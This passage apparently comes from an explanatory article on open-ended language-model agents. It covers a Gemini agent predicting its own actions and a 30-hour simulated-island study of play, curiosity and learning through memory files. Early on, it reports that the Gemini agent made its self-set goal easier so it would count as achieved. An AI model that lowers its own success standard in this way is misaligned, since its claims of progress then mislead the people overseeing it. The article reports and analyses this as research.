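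These agents had no environment to act in, so they had little way of checking whether they had reached a goal. One o3 agent used its existing knowledge of ant colonies to invent a variant of an ant-inspired search algorithm, wrote a program to test it and found four bugs by reasoning through the code. It couldn't run the program, so it couldn't check whether the algorithm worked.

A Gemini 2.5 Pro agent set itself the clearly testable goal of predicting its own first action in the next cycle. It predicted that it would message the operator, but it read its notes instead. For the next attempt, it predicted only some kind of internal reflection, which included any use of its memory, so the goal was much easier to reach. An agent that writes its own achievement function can always make progress by lowering the standard, and nothing in this set-up would have prevented that.

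The choice of goals was also less free than it looks. *LLM Agents Beyond Utility* (2025), which adapted an agent to generate its own tasks, points out that the design or prompt always constrains such an agent's goals, even when the prompt is vague. Szeider's prompt described the agent as "designed for continuous exploration", and an agent that can only write notes is likely to explore ideas, including ideas about itself. Ordinary conversations may constrain models in a similar way. *Attractor States Emerge in Multi-Turn LLM Conversations* (2026) reports that long exchanges develop attractor states, which are patterns a system drifts into and tends to stay in.

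### Thirty hours on an island

*Is this machine playing?* connected coding assistants to a body on a simulated island with platforms of different heights, twelve cubes, a rock and a ring. An agent received the positions of these objects as text and could walk, jump, and pick up, place or throw things. It also kept files of what had happened and what it had learned. Every hour, the system reset the island and restarted the agent, which kept only its files.

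The main experiment consisted of thirteen 30-hour runs with Claude Opus 4.7. The agents stacked towers, climbed, threw cubes through the ring, bowled with the rock, drew pictures with the cubes and ran experiments on the island's physics. Eight reached the Spire, the highest point, the first in hour 2 and the last in hour 30. The agents all started under the same conditions but soon diverged.

Other models did much less. Five agents with GPT-5.5 and five with Kimi K2.6 also ran for 30 hours. Only one GPT-5.5 agent recorded building a tower, no Kimi agent recorded laying out a pattern, and only one of the ten reported reaching the Spire. The GPT-5.5 agents spent more of their time resting or editing their files. Each model used a different coding assistant, so the model may not explain the whole difference. Smaller Claude models make a cleaner comparison because they came from the same company.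 A language model scored how playful the agents' activities were over the first ten hours, and Opus 4.7's total was about five times Haiku 4.5's, with Sonnet 4.5 in between.

The variety didn't always last. In the run that the paper illustrates in detail, the agent spent its first 13 hours or so on climbing, sports and experiments, then laid patterns on the ground from hour 15 to hour 30. It made a sundial, a star, an octagon and a series of constellations, all from the same objects. Another agent, number 12, drew a new figure every hour for at least 25 hours in a row. At the start of an hour, it checked its list of earlier figures and chose a shape that wasn't on it.

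This is much like judging novelty by name. A butterfly and a sailboat are different entries on the list, but drawing either one means carrying twelve cubes to chosen spots. The researchers count this repetition with variation as one of four signs of play, along with self-made rules, make-believe and activity for its own sake. It also resembles the endless silverware arrangements that Zhang and colleagues used as an example of learnable but pointless goals. The behavior fits both descriptions, and whether it matters more as play or as a pointless goal depends on whether the agent is supposed to be learning something.

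Agents like these may still get stuck. In earlier trials without the hourly restarts, they became less active after a few hours and often fell into idle loops. The restarts helped, and agents that stopped received an automatic request to go on doing whatever they wanted, but some idled anyway. After building a spiral galaxy, the agent in the illustrated run wrote that it was resting and answered each new message with a single full stop. The restarts may also have encouraged the patterns, because nothing an agent built could last more than an hour.

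### Told to be curious

Most of the agents had a file describing them as naturally curious, easily bored and fond of exploring. To test its effect, the researchers ran five more Opus 4.7 agents without the file and with a much shorter prompt, and saw no clear difference in the range of activities. The GPT-5.5 and Kimi agents did much less even though they had the file. The description therefore seems neither necessary nor sufficient for variety, though five runs may be too few to detect a moderate effect. The agents without the file also had memory files with instructions for recording techniques and hypotheses, which may have nudged them towards experiments.

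Whether any of this counts as curiosity depends partly on the definition. In *Sampling Is Not Curiosity*, Amayuelas, Piękos and colleagues (2026) would reserve the word for agents that predict how their environment will respond, improve those predictions through interaction, choose actions for how much they are likely to improve the predictions, and keep what they learn beyond their immediate context. An agent that explores without an assigned target must also choose what to investigate. They argue that current language-model agents don't meet this standard and merely vary their actions at random.

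The island agents come closer than that description suggests. One noticed that a cube thrown in mid-jump went unusually high. It proposed that the cube kept the agent's upward speed and predicted that a throw on the way down would therefore fall short. It confirmed the prediction and saved the result in its files. That episode seems to meet all the conditions, since Amayuelas and colleagues allow the predictions to be stored as written hypotheses. But nothing in the system calculates expected learning, and the same agent later spent 15 hours on patterns, so it evidently didn't choose all its activities this way.

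### What the agents learned, and mislearned

To test whether the 30 hours had taught the agents anything, the researchers gave each of the thirteen Opus agents four assigned tasks, with an hour per task. They compared their results with those of thirteen agents that ran the same model but started with empty memory files.

| Task | After 30 hours | No experience |
|---|---|---|
| Build as many five-block towers as possible | 8 of 13 built more than two, at most 16 | 2 of 13 built more than two, at most 6 |
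| Put objects on the Spire | 10.3 on average | 3.5 on average |
| Throw a block onto the Spire without climbing | 3 of 13 failed | more than half failed |
| Build the tallest tower | similar | similar |

The model hadn't changed, so any advantage had to come from the files. The researchers confirmed this by deleting individual pieces of knowledge from them. The island's twelve cubes are enough for only two five-block towers, but throwing the rock hard enough creates more cubes. When the researchers removed every mention of this trick from one agent's files, its average fell from six towers to two, while its results on the other tasks stayed the same. When they removed the mid-jump throw from another agent's files, that agent took 19 minutes instead of one to get a block onto the Spire.

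This is good evidence that unassigned activity can teach useful skills. It doesn't show that free choice teaches them efficiently, because the researchers didn't compare these agents with any that had spent 30 hours on assigned tasks. They also tested the agents only at the end, so it is unclear whether the later hours of pattern-making improved the agents' skills.

The files also preserved mistakes. One agent had wrongly recorded that placing blocks was an unreliable way to stack them and that it should throw them instead. It was among the worst tower builders, and its towers became significantly taller when the researchers deleted the belief. Two of the experienced agents built towers only four blocks high, lower than the worst result among agents without experience.

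A false belief can also narrow the goals an agent sets itself. Agent 12, which drew a new figure every hour, measured one of its jumps, found that it rose about two centimetres and marked the result as verified. It concluded in its notes that climbing was "a dead end". Other agents regularly jumped onto platforms by moving forward as they jumped, but agent 12 never stood on one, either in its 30 hours or in the tests. It had ruled out climbing goals that it could have reached, which may be part of why it kept drawing.

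The robot arm's selection rule protected it from this mistake because it kept sampling goals that seemed hopeless. The island agents had no such rule, and whether they retried something was largely luck. In the illustrated run, the agent had recorded that the rock couldn't be placed, but it later tried again from a greater height, succeeded, and used the rock as a step to reach the Spire.
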